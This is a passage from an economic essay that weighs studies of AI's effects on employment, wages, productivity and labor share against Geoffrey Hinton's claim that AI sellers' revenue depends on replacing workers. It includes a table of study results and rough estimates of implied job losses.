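These results conflict less than they seem to. A computer science graduate who waits tables counts as employed, so unemployment doesn't rise, but the graduate earns less. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons also include graduates in every subject. If the most exposed degrees account for a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall among them lowers the overall figure by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss.

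Studies of all workers find even less. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, although it found hints that hiring of young workers had slowed. Kaymak found such a rise in unemployment eight months later. The date may explain the difference, but Anthropic also ranked occupations' exposure partly by how much people use AI in them, while Kaymak ranked it by what AI can do.

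In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a report from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found no effect on employment across 321 occupations but weaker real wage growth where people use AI most. They estimate that this costs workers $28 billion a year. If that were right, employers could be gaining from AI at workers' expense without cutting jobs. I would be cautious about this result because the losses are largest among low-paid service workers, whose wage growth was unusually fast just after the pandemic and likely to slow anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI.

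| Study | Who | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25 | Employment in exposed jobs | 19% below less exposed peers |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers of all ages | Employment | No widespread displacement |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Young people in France | Permanent hires in exposed jobs | Larger fall than in other jobs |
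| Bergeaud and colleagues | French companies using AI intensively | Total employment | No significant difference |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New US graduates with exposed degrees | Initial employment and earnings | Down 5 points and 13% |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates | Unemployment | No significant rise |
| Kaymak | US workers in exposed jobs | Unemployment | Larger rise, through slower job finding |
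| Edlich and Slok | US workers in exposed jobs | Employment and real wages | No job effect; weaker wage growth |

### The whole economy

US unemployment rose from 3.6 percent in November 2022 to about 4.4 percent at the end of 2025. That added well over a million people to the unemployed, but the rate was still low by historical standards. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes nearly all of the recent rise to people taking longer to leave unemployment. Job-finding rates fell further in occupations highly exposed to AI. They fell furthest among people with stable work histories, so beginners aren't the only ones having more trouble finding work.

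The labor market has since improved. In September 2026 the economist Guy Berger saw mounting evidence that its recovery had regained momentum (Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*), and in October still found the data stronger than in the summer. An economy losing millions of jobs to AI without creating others would not show this improvement, so the mass unemployment Hinton predicts has not started.

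Total employment is a poor test of whether the investment depends on replacing workers. If call centers replace a million agents with AI and those agents all find work in hotels, the unemployment rate stays the same, but AI sellers can still collect part of the money that used to go to the agents' wages.

Productivity is a better test, because replacing labor means producing the same output with fewer people. JPMorgan's $650 billion figure corresponds to 32.5 million jobs' worth of work. If a third of that work were in the US, it would equal about 7 percent of the country's 160 million jobs, and replacing it over five years would add about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. US productivity grew by a little over 2 percent in 2025, close to its average since 1947, so there was no sign of an increase that large. Augmenting workers would also raise productivity, so even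 a boom would not show whether replacement or augmentation was responsible.

Labor's share of income should also fall if AI replaces workers on a large scale. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put that share at 53.8 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The share has fallen by roughly ten points since about 2000, mostly before ChatGPT was released, so the record low is not clear evidence for Hinton's claim. If AI replaced a third of the $2.6 trillion in wages and the affected workers earned nothing elsewhere, workers' share of national output would fall by about another three points. A fall of that size would be hard to separate from the older trend.

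### Measured and implied job losses

A high estimate of AI's effect so far would attribute the whole shortfall in the ADP data to AI. Roughly 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If 57 percent of them work in the more exposed occupations, as in the ADP sample, and employment there is 21 percentage points behind, the shortfall is about 1.4 million jobs. The American Community Survey showed a gap a sixth as large through 2024, which would reduce the estimate to about 240,000.

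Both numbers are tiny next to the 32.5 million jobs' worth of work in the strong version of the claim, but most of the data centers behind the $650 billion haven't been built, so they can't have replaced any workers yet. Comparing the numbers with today's revenue is fairer to Hinton.

At $60,000 a year for a young worker, 1.4 million jobs cost employers $84 billion a year. If AI costs a quarter to a half as much, its sellers would collect $21 billion to $42 billion, or about 20 to 40 percent of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic take in. With the lower estimate of 240,000 jobs, they would collect only $4 billion to $7 billion. The data are equally compatible with replacement already being "one of the main sources" of revenue and with it being a minor one, but they don't support the idea that it is the only one.

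Even this comparison is rough because, like the earlier one with the finance executives' forecast, it sets worldwide revenue against American jobs. Employment also responds late. A company may pay for AI for a year or two before it trusts the results enough to leave a vacancy open, so this year's revenue could correspond to job losses that appear in 2028. If the revenue comes from AI that helps workers rather than replacing them, it may not correspond to any job losses.

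Future data would support Hinton's claim more strongly if experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI began to fall behind as young workers have, or if companies that spend heavily on AI shrank their workforces while similar companies didn't and output held up at both. The case would be stronger still if job losses continued to follow automation and grew along with AI revenue. The young workers' gap did widen from 15 to 19 percent in a year, as that pattern would predict, but the lack of a gap among older workers does not fit it.

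The strong version of Hinton's claim would be hard to defend if AI sellers reached the roughly $270 billion in annual revenue that a trillion dollars of capital spending requires, while employment in occupations exposed to AI kept pace with other occupations for several years. Steady employment alongside disappointing revenue would be much weaker evidence against it. A recession would make the employment data harder to interpret, since employers stop hiring young people in almost any downturn, with or without AI.
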